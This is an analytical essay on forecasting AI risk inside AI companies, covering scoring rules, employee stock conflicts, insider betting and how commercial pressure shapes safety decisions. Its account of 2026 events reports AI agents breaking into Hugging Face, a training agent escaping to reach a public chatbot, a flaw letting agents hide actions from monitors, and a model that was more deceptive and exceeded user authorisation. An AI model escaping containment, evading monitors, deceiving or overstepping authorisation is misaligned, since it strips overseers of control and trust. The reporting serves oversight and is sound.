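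Most supposed tests of the truth serum didn't explain to participants how it works. Researchers just told them that honest answers would earn the most, and this often worked. In one experiment, people who were asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings. Those who were also told that honesty would earn the most said 47 per cent, close to the 44 per cent given by people who really had to donate. The claim is true of a proper scoring rule if people care about their average payment. With the truth serum, it is true only if everyone else is honest too, so a company that told its staff this could be deceiving them.

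A self-resolving market uses its own price to determine who gets paid. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that has some chance of closing after each report. If that chance is 5 per cent, the market lasts 20 reports on average. Almost everyone is paid according to how close they were to the final forecast, which can stand in for the truth because the last person has seen all the earlier reports.

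Two experiments have tested similar markets. In one, people saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but many participants failed a comprehension test and may not have known which kind of market they were in. In the other, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse.

If a market pays out according to its own final price, only the traders' expectation that others will be honest connects that price to reality. If they all think the price will end at 2 per cent, they profit by keeping it there. Ford's market in new car features worked somewhat like this once it paid out that way.

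Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions without a checkable answer. He doesn't yet recommend using them in business or policy, because the evidence is sparse and most of the methods are too complicated for participants to understand. For forecasts of severe harm, a company would do better to pay people for their time and ask for their reasons. It could add a small reward for predicting an outside panel's conclusions, but it should score people on real outcomes wherever it can.

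### How many people, and under what names

An ordinary poll works with five to ten people per question. Reciprocal scoring needs two groups, probably with at least a dozen people in each because of the problem of private knowledge.

Twenty-four people would need about 17 hours in total to answer ten questions at the speed of the ordinary participants in Karger and colleagues' trial, or about 54 hours at the superforecasters' speed. Keeping forecasts up to date takes more time, and people in the two-week COVID-19 study made about four forecasts per question. The company can save time by having people type a number. Lehmann mentions a study in which choosing from lists of options took people twice as long and made them more likely to drop out.

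Some staff will also need training. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their 1,479 participants for giving logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions, such as a 25 per cent chance that a figure would be below 100 but a 5 per cent chance that it would be below 120. Software can catch such errors as people type.

It is harder to decide whether forecasts should be anonymous. An engineer may be unwilling to put her name to a forecast that her manager's safeguard has a 60 per cent chance of failing. Yagudin and colleagues add that staff may resent forecasting scores if the company uses them to rank managers or decide promotions. In reciprocal scoring, anonymity also makes it harder for friends in different groups to coordinate their answers.

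But a decision-maker learns more from a forecast when she knows the reasons for it, and colleagues can correct a mistake only if they can see it. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to a team's discussion and having outside judges reward the best explanations, which also discourages laziness. Complete anonymity would make it impossible to credit anyone for this work or record their accuracy.

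A company could have staff forecast under permanent pseudonyms, and only a coordinator outside their chain of command would know who they are. Colleagues could then argue with "Forecaster 12" and see how accurate she had been, and the coordinator could still pay her. This seems sensible, but it would not keep everyone anonymous. If only three people have seen a test log, anyone who cites it is easy to identify, so the coordinator may need to rewrite some explanations before sharing them.

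## When staff have other money at stake

A reward for accuracy competes with any outside stake, meaning anything else the forecaster gains or loses from the decision. At an AI company, the biggest outside stake is usually the employee's stock in the company.

Suppose an engineer holds $3 million of her employer's stock. She thinks a model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a dangerous-capability test. Reporting 30 per cent instead of 10 would raise the chance of a delayed release by one percentage point, and a delay would cut the stock price by 5 per cent. On average, honesty costs her:

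$3,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = $1,500

Under the $500 Brier-score payment described earlier, reporting 10 per cent costs her only $20.

Raising the payment helps less than one might expect. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the benefit to her stock grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small misreport costs almost nothing and even a modest stake makes some shading worthwhile. In this example, shading by 20 points is worth $1,500, or $7,500 for a full 100 points. The misreport that earns her the most is:

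7,500 ÷ (2 × maximum payment)

With a $500 payment, the formula gives a figure far above 100 per cent, so she would report zero. To keep her report within two percentage points of her true belief, the company would have to offer up to $187,500 per question.

### How realistic the example is

The result depends heavily on how much stock a person has and how far one forecast can move the decision. Keeping the 5 per cent fall, these are some possibilities:

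| Forecaster | Stock | Effect on the chance of delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200 staff in a poll | $3 million | 0.1 points | $150 |
| One of 20 staff in a poll | $3 million | 1 point | $1,500 |
| One of 20 staff in a poll | $10 million | 1 point | $5,000 |
| Head of the test team | $30 million | 10 points | $150,000 |

Adding more forecasters to a poll doesn't cancel an error that they all have a reason to make. One person has little influence on the average of a large poll, but if all 20 people in a poll own stock and each lowers their forecast by 20 points as a result, the average also falls by 20 points.

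A delay may not lower a company's share price. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next generation of models from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* put the rise at 8 per cent, to $99. This is only one day's price change at one company, and Anthropic had described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted. Investors might react differently to a delay after a model had failed a safety review.

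The stock can also give staff a reason to be honest. If a disaster would halve the share price, and the engineer's honest forecast made that disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely, the reduction in risk would be worth $1,500 to her, exactly offsetting her loss from the possible delay. She would give this benefit less weight if she planned to sell before a disaster was likely to happen.

Many people who work on safety care about more than money. An engineer who would gladly give up $1,500 to prevent harm may forecast honestly, or she may exaggerate the danger because she wants a delay. In the second case, her concern for safety is also an outside stake, so a company can't assume that all its staff will err towards optimism.

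It is unclear how often employees think this way. Traders in Google's internal prediction market became more optimistic after a good day for the company's stock, but that could reflect their mood rather than any calculation. No public study has measured whether AI company staff with more stock give lower forecasts of risk.

### What staff own

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its current and former employees held stock options that, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, including about $73 billion on options they could already exercise.

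The listing documents don't show how this wealth is distributed. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million in stock and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, counts only vested stock and estimates that 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Reuters couldn't verify either firm's estimates. If Hill is right, the typical employee has more than three times as much stock as the engineer in the example.

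The share price has moved a lot. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes an April sale in which investors and staff could sell shares at about $25.91, less than a third of the listing price. After the listing, the stock fell below $83 and then climbed to 45 per cent above the listing price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. An engineer whose holding was worth $3 million at the listing would have been about $1.35 million richer within weeks. With swings that large, she might not notice an expected loss of $1,500, or she might start to watch anything that could affect the price.

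Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's annual results. After that, most must sell through preset plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, and that the legal minimum is 30. These rules are meant to reduce insider trading and let executives speak more openly with staff.

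These plans would make an internal forecasting system easier to run, because an employee who saw a forecast of a delay couldn't quickly sell her stock. But if her plan was due to sell shares on 15 March, she would still prefer that nobody raised the alarm on 1 March. Some employees have also pledged shares to charity under a scheme in which Anthropic contributes up to three times the amount, so a fall in the price might reduce their donations as well as their savings.

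OpenAI's stock is not publicly traded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that its listing had moved to 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, or up to $11 million each on average. About 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

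Without a daily share price, OpenAI's staff wouldn't see the market react to each safety decision. They would have reason to care most about decisions made shortly before a share sale, a funding round or the listing. The company could therefore compare forecasts from those periods with forecasts on similar questions from other times.

### Changing the outcome

Besides misreporting a forecast, an employee may be able to influence the outcome being forecast. An engineer who has bet that a misuse filter will miss its deadline can make money by working slowly. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models how much of this manipulation to expect within a company and how it affects prices. If other traders anticipate the manipulation, the price will partly reflect how they expect their colleagues to change the outcome.

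For a safety team, the most worrying case is a tester who runs an evaluation and also forecasts its result. Suppose that with her best effort at prompts and tools the model has a 35 per cent chance of passing, and that with less effort the chance is 15 per cent. If she forecasts honestly in each case, the $500 scheme pays her an average of:

- best effort: $500 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.65) ≈ $386
- less effort: $500 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ $436

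She earns $50 more by doing a worse job, because the result becomes easier to predict. Her stock could give her a much larger incentive to do so. If a pass makes a delay 50 percentage points more likely, her weaker effort makes a delay 10 points less likely. That reduction is worth $15,000 to someone with $3 million in stock.

Her forecasting record wouldn't reveal this. Models would pass about 15 per cent of the tests she gave them a 15 per cent chance of passing, so she would look well calibrated while the company underestimated what its models could do. The company needs a second team to repeat some of the tests and see whether the models score higher.

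Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, look for payment rules under which nobody profits from making things worse for the company. Suppose an engineer thinks a filter has a 50 per cent chance of being ready on time. The $500 scheme pays her $375 on average for an honest forecast. If she could ensure that the filter was late, she would forecast zero per cent and collect $500. One way to remove this incentive is to add a bonus for the outcome the company wants.

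If every forecaster also gets a $500 bonus when the filter is ready on time, honest work earns her an average of $375 + $250 = $625, while sabotage still earns $500. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so it gives her no new reason to misreport. But it has to be at least as large as the maximum forecasting payment. With a bonus of only $250, someone who thought the filter had a 10 per cent chance of being ready on time would expect to earn $480 by working honestly and $500 by making sure it failed.

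The protection is expensive because anyone in the scheme might be able to cause harm, so everyone needs the bonus. With 50 forecasters, the company could pay an extra $25,000 for one question. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any such rule grows in proportion to the number of participants.

The company also must choose carefully which outcome to reward. A bonus for a low score on a weapons test would encourage testers to hide a dangerous ability. In the example, the company should pay the tester a bonus if the model passes, because it wants to find out what the model can do. She would then earn about $561 with her best effort and $511 with less. This reverses the effect of the forecasting payment, though the extra $50 would do little to offset $15,000 in stock. The bonus could also tempt her to give the model hints, so someone else would have to check the logs.

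### Distorting the price

A trader who wants a different decision can try to move the price, even if she expects to lose money. Her success depends on how the other traders respond. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) analyses a market with one such trader. The others don't know exactly which price she wants, but they know which way she tends to push and allow for it. Her losing trades also make it more profitable for them to find out the truth, so the price can be more accurate than it would be without her.

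An earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter supports part of this. Some participants had an incentive to distort the price, but the others adjusted the offers they were willing to accept, and the price was no less accurate.

Experiments in real markets have had mixed results on whether manipulation has a lasting effect on prices. For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets in an election market in 2000 and studied historical attempts to move election odds. Prices changed at first but soon returned close to where they had been. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities.

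An internal market on a secret test would usually lack all three. It might have 20 traders and few trades, and outsiders couldn't publish estimates of a test they didn't know about. If the committee met two weeks after someone distorted the price, much of the distortion could remain.

Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on traders who gain by correcting the price. At an AI company, the people best able to correct a manipulated price would often share the manipulator's interest in keeping it low. An engineer who noticed that a risk was underpriced, for example, might win $50 of play money by pushing the price up, but she would also increase the chance of a delay that could hurt the value of her stock.

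### Bets on public markets

Staff can also use confidential information to bet on public prediction markets. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information on sites such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company's policy forbids staff to use such information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets".

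Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 bets from 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This pattern suggests insider trading, but the accounts are pseudonymous. One person may have opened several of them, and some bettors may have relied on rumours or luck.

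Three months later, US authorities charged a Google software engineer with using internal search data to bet on which names would top the company's annual list of popular searches. They allege that he made about $1.2 million on Polymarket. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) lists the criminal charges as commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil case the same day. The engineer's lawyer declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026), and the allegations were unproven when the case opened.

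Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls this the first such case against an employee of a public company. A month earlier, authorities charged a US soldier with using classified military information to place bets. The cases show that the regulator treats using an employer's secrets to bet as potential fraud, whether the employer is a government or a business.

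Company rules have been slower to adapt. Most insider-trading policies cover stocks and similar securities. Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* points out that these policies may not mention event contracts, because those are generally swaps rather than securities. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends banning staff from betting on their own employer and requiring people in sensitive jobs to disclose their accounts on betting sites. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that GoDaddy has extended its insider-trading policy to prediction markets.

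The betting sites have changed their position too. Polymarket's chief executive called it "cool" in 2025 that the site gave people a financial incentive to reveal information. In early 2026 its competitor Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

None of these cases involved an internal market, but they give a company's lawyers good reason to worry about one. An internal market combines what many employees know into a single number that any of them could use to trade elsewhere. Suppose the internal price implies an 85 per cent chance that a new model will launch by Friday, while a public site charges 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. An employee who bought 10,000 contracts would pay $4,000 and expect to receive $8,500. Without the internal market, she might have had to ask a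 dozen colleagues to learn as much.

Play money has legal advantages, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the internal price to bet on a public site. Play money also makes the reward for accuracy even smaller compared with the value of an employee's stock.

The company can also restrict which questions it asks. A forecast of how many tasks a model will complete is harder to turn into a public bet than a forecast of its launch date. But staff who know the company's capability thresholds may be able to infer that a high score means a delay, so a restricted question can still be valuable to an insider.

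Logging who opens each forecast helps the company investigate a leak. If a suspicious bet appears two hours after a price changes and only 15 people saw the change, the company can start with those 15. The log can't prove who placed the bet, and one of them may have told a friend who placed it.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

A company loses little by excluding the people who make the final decision from forecasting. An executive who forecasts that a model will launch by 1 May can make her forecast come true by ordering the launch. If she is excluded, she can still read everyone else's forecasts, and her colleagues may be less afraid of contradicting her.

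Testers are harder to exclude because they often know the most. A company could have them share written evidence with the other forecasters without submitting a scored probability themselves. Alternatively, each test team could forecast only other teams' tests. Either arrangement removes the reward for making a result predictable, but a tester with a lot of company stock would still have a reason to leave out worrying evidence.

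Outside forecasters usually own no stock in the company. In the Active Site trial, superforecasters came closest to the actual results. But a consultant who hopes for another contract may avoid unwelcome conclusions, and an outsider can bet on a public site as easily as an employee can. The company would have to check whether the forecasters hold investments in it or its competitors, ban outside bets, and share enough confidential evidence for them to make useful forecasts. It could pay a fixed fee and agree in advance to hire them for several releases, so that they wouldn't lose future work over one high estimate of risk.

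Sealed forecasts, which nobody opens until after the decision, remove the conflict more completely. If a forecast can't affect a delay, the engineer can't expect to lose money on her stock by being honest, so even a small reward for accuracy makes honesty worthwhile. The drawback is that the committee can't use the forecast to make its decision.

A company could therefore seal only some of the forecasts. Suppose it randomly assigns 20 staff to give forecasts that go to the committee and 20 to give sealed ones. If the first group averages 12 per cent and the second 20, a wish to influence the decision may explain the difference. If individual forecasts typically vary by about 12 points, an 8-point gap on one question could still be chance, but the same gap on ten separate questions would be hard to attribute to chance. The proposal is untested, and it works only if staff believe the sealed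 forecasts will stay sealed.

Having staff disclose their holdings is easier, since the company that grants the stock already has most of the figures. A coordinator could sort forecasters into broad bands, such as under $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, and over $10 million, and see whether people with more stock give lower estimates of risk. A difference between bands wouldn't necessarily show bias, because the longest-serving employees tend to own the most stock and may also be the best informed. Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place, so it is more useful for detecting bias than for preventing it.

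Anthropic has tried to limit the conflict at board level. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees", who generally elect a majority of the board. The trust's share gives it no claim on the company's profits. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and most of them own a great deal of stock.

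## How commercial pressure affects what is done with a forecast

A company that collects forecasts about its own models has a stake in them, as its employees do, because it can lose customers, investors and its lead over competitors if a release is delayed. Its executives can leave out awkward questions, make staff reluctant to give unwelcome answers, or give the board a flattering summary. They can also read an accurate forecast and release the model anyway. AI developers have disclosed so few forecasts that most of the evidence comes from how they handle test results and safety reports.

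### The GPT-4 launch

OpenAI once asked skilled forecasters about a release decision and published some of what they said. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, the company said it worried about starting a race that might lower developers' safety standards, spread bad norms, and bring more advanced AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk".

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The possible changes included the timing, the publicity and how the company sold access to the model. These were conditional forecasts like those a decision market is meant to produce, but they involved no trading.

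The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the day it published the system card. It had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it was worried about acceleration. It did not wait another six months, which would have moved the launch to September, and it gave no reason for rejecting the delay. On publicity, it wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet approach when a model has new abilities that people can easily use, probably referring to ChatGPT. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment, without mentioning the forecasts there.

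This doesn't prove that OpenAI overruled its forecasters for commercial reasons. It may have thought that the benefits of an earlier launch outweighed some extra acceleration. Outsiders can't judge that, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of forecasters, their probabilities or the indicators they predicted. Going ahead might have been reasonable if a delay would have cut the chance of a rival rushing out a model from 60 to 55 per cent, but it would have been much harder to justify if the cut had been from 60 to 20 per cent.

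Nobody can score the forecasts about a delayed launch, because that launch never happened. OpenAI could have scored any forecasts about the launch it chose. It called its method "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates, but it doesn't seem to have published any scores or other follow-up.

### Choosing the questions

OpenAI asked its GPT-4 forecasters a question that was likely to produce an inconvenient answer, so commercial pressure doesn't always stop developers from asking such questions. There is no public case of an AI developer refusing to let forecasters consider a safety question, but outsiders would rarely learn that a question had been left out.

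Developers' agreements with outside assessors offer closer evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed that METR would look for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what developers or users want) in its largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. None of the four organisations OpenAI chose will check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments.

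A company could narrow its forecasting questions in the same way. It might ask staff, "Will our monitors catch a test agent that tries to hide its actions?" but not "Will we release a model this year without every safeguard our framework requires?" The second question is about the executives who would have to approve it. The executives could also have a legitimate reason to omit a question, as the Waymo vice-president may have had when he restricted information about safety measures.

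### What staff feel able to say

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has given a rare first-hand account of pressure on a developer's risk assessments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or for automated AI research, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked these abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

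This is one person's account, and it supports the change he was arguing for. But it is awkward for an employee to admit, which makes it more believable. It is also consistent with the warning from Anthropic's earlier forecasters that tying a pause to their estimates could distort those estimates.

Staff may also fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account.

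Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who has heard about them may hesitate to record a 40 per cent chance that her company's safeguard will fail. No one has measured whether AI company staff give lower estimates of risk when they fear for their jobs or when a launch is near. Staff who own company stock have a separate reason to give lower estimates.

### Summarising the answers

A summary can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose ten employees estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious incident. Six say 1 per cent, two say 3 per cent and two say 20 per cent. A manager could truthfully report any of these:

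- The median estimate is 1 per cent.
- Eight of the ten put the chance at 3 per cent or less.
- The average estimate is 5.2 per cent.

In the earlier example of a $250 million safeguard, the company should add the safeguard if the chance of an incident is above 5 per cent. The average of the forecasters' answers is above that threshold, but the median is not. A manager who wants to release the model can choose the median after seeing the answers.

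No public record shows commercial pressure changing what an AI company did with a forecast. The nearest evidence is METR's outside review, first published on 8 May, of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR's own research had also found that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions.

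The review shows that a reviewer with access to Anthropic's reasoning can find problems in a summary that decision-makers might otherwise have accepted. It doesn't show that Anthropic slanted its report, since haste or inexperience can produce a weak analysis as easily as commercial pressure can.

### Less time for testing

Pressure to launch also affects how much evidence forecasters have. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

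Even GPT-4's longer schedule left important tests unfinished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found that they could not. But the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which improved on some of the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model with fine-tuning, but released it without those tests. A forecast of their results would have been useful at that point.

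Outside investigators have had little time too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another non-profit sent three researchers to investigate. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

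With less testing, the elicitation gap is likely to be larger and forecasts should be less certain. A rushed company also has less time to collect forecasts. Two rounds of a Delphi poll might fit into a week, but engineers who spend that week finishing the tests may have no time to answer.

### Clauses about competitors

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That judgement is a forecast, and OpenAI's staff may be under commercial pressure when they make it because a rival has just released a model.

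These clauses shift attention from the total risk to the risk that a company's own model adds. Suppose competitors' models already create a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident, and a company's new model would add half a percentage point. The company can present its contribution as small. But if five companies in turn release such models on this reasoning, the yearly risk rises to 4.5 per cent. A safety committee should therefore see forecasts of both the total risk and the share from the company's own model.

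OpenAI's Charter, quoted in the *GPT-4 System Card*, promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a numerical forecast, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not specify who would make the estimate. An executive who wanted to keep competing could therefore avoid the trigger by putting the chance at 45 per cent.

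### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its original policy's implied commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

One of Karnofsky's reasons depended on a forecast by Anthropic's leaders, who saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He cites RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security it had defined was not yet possible.

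Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would usually do little good. Some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. It also might not persuade governments to act, because a company can spend a long time unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused in this situation would look alarmist, but he doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances.

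He adds that the old rule distorted Anthropic's daily work. Staff faced goals they couldn't reach, while more useful security improvements got less attention. The company now sets its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its Risk Reports carry no automatic penalty for finding that the risk is high.

A critic who replied to the post considers the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had also argued for years that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before having to meet it. Employees dismissed this and told the critic to trust the company's head of security. The critic thinks this shows that Anthropic is bad at judging whether it can solve hard safety problems.

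An internal poll might have exposed the problem earlier. In 2024, Anthropic could have asked its security engineers how likely the company was to meet this security standard before a model crossed the threshold. If most had said 10 per cent, the company would have known that its policy would probably lead to a pause or a rewrite, and it could have started changing its plans or its promise then.

The case also shows that leaders can respond to a worrying forecast by changing the rule. Karnofsky has a good argument that an unrealistic rule produces bad risk assessments, because people look for ways to avoid triggering it. But if a high estimate no longer triggers anything, the company can ignore it more easily. Karnofsky accepts that the new goals may be weaker incentives, but he hopes that public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough.

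### The pauses of 2026

Developers also made several costly safety decisions in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes this to the Hugging Face breach and to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay on hold for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

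OpenAI stopped training again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline used a network flaw to reach a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

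During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, described weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

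At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it was also more deceptive and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between these qualities and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep improving the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

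These decisions are good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company does, but weaker evidence that companies will sacrifice profit for safety. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so shelving the model may have served OpenAI's commercial interests too. By autumn, regulators and the press were also watching the company closely, so another incident would have done it more harm.

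None of the public accounts of OpenAI's decisions mentions a forecast. Incidents prompted the September pause, and test results led OpenAI to shelve the model. The August pause came closest to involving a forecast, because OpenAI paused work when it thought Astra might have reached the threshold, before finishing its evaluation. Someone must have judged this likely enough to justify the pause, but OpenAI hasn't published a probability.

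Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next models until January is another possible case. It was a precaution that no incident had prompted, so it relied on some expectation about the future. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic asked its staff for probabilities or whether a few executives made the judgement informally.

A company that has paused training can use forecasts to help decide whether to resume. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it could have asked staff how likely another agent was to reach the internet within three months, a question that resolves quickly. If the average answer had been 30 per cent, the executives would have had to explain why they considered the repairs sufficient.

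### Protecting the forecast inside the company

People outside the product team should write the questions, since they have less to lose from the answers. Using a fixed list of questions for every release would also help. If the company always asks whether a second round of elicitation will push the model over a threshold, a manager who wants to drop the question has to do so openly and give a reason. Nobody has tested either measure at an AI company.

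Forecasters can submit their answers before the test results arrive, and someone outside the team can keep a dated copy. This stops a manager from quietly revising a forecast to match the result, or from collecting a second round of answers and discarding the first. The company should also choose in advance the formula for combining the answers.

A board that receives the forecasts directly can compare them with management's summary. In the example of the ten employees, directors would see the two estimates of 20 per cent and could ask for the reasons. This would be most useful at a company like OpenAI, whose board can reverse the chief executive's decision. But directors may own stock too, and they can't do much with a forecast that arrives the night before a launch.

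Publishing accuracy records would let outsiders check whether a company's forecasts deserve trust. A single average could hide the failures that matter. Suppose staff answer 40 easy questions about schedules with an average Brier score of 0.02 and four safety questions with an average of 0.5. The overall average is:

(40 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 44 ≈ 0.06

A company's overall forecasting score can look excellent even if its staff would have done better on the safety questions by answering 50 per cent every time. The company should therefore publish separate scores for each kind of question and list the questions it cancelled. It could delay publication by about six months to protect its plans.

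Outside forecasters can give unwelcome answers more easily because their careers don't depend on the company. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasters gave such an answer when they predicted that delaying the model's release would reduce acceleration. But this safeguard was limited because OpenAI still chose what to publish and when to release the model.

### Embedded evaluators

The most promising new safeguard is to place outside researchers inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive promised this in September 2026, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since offered very different terms.

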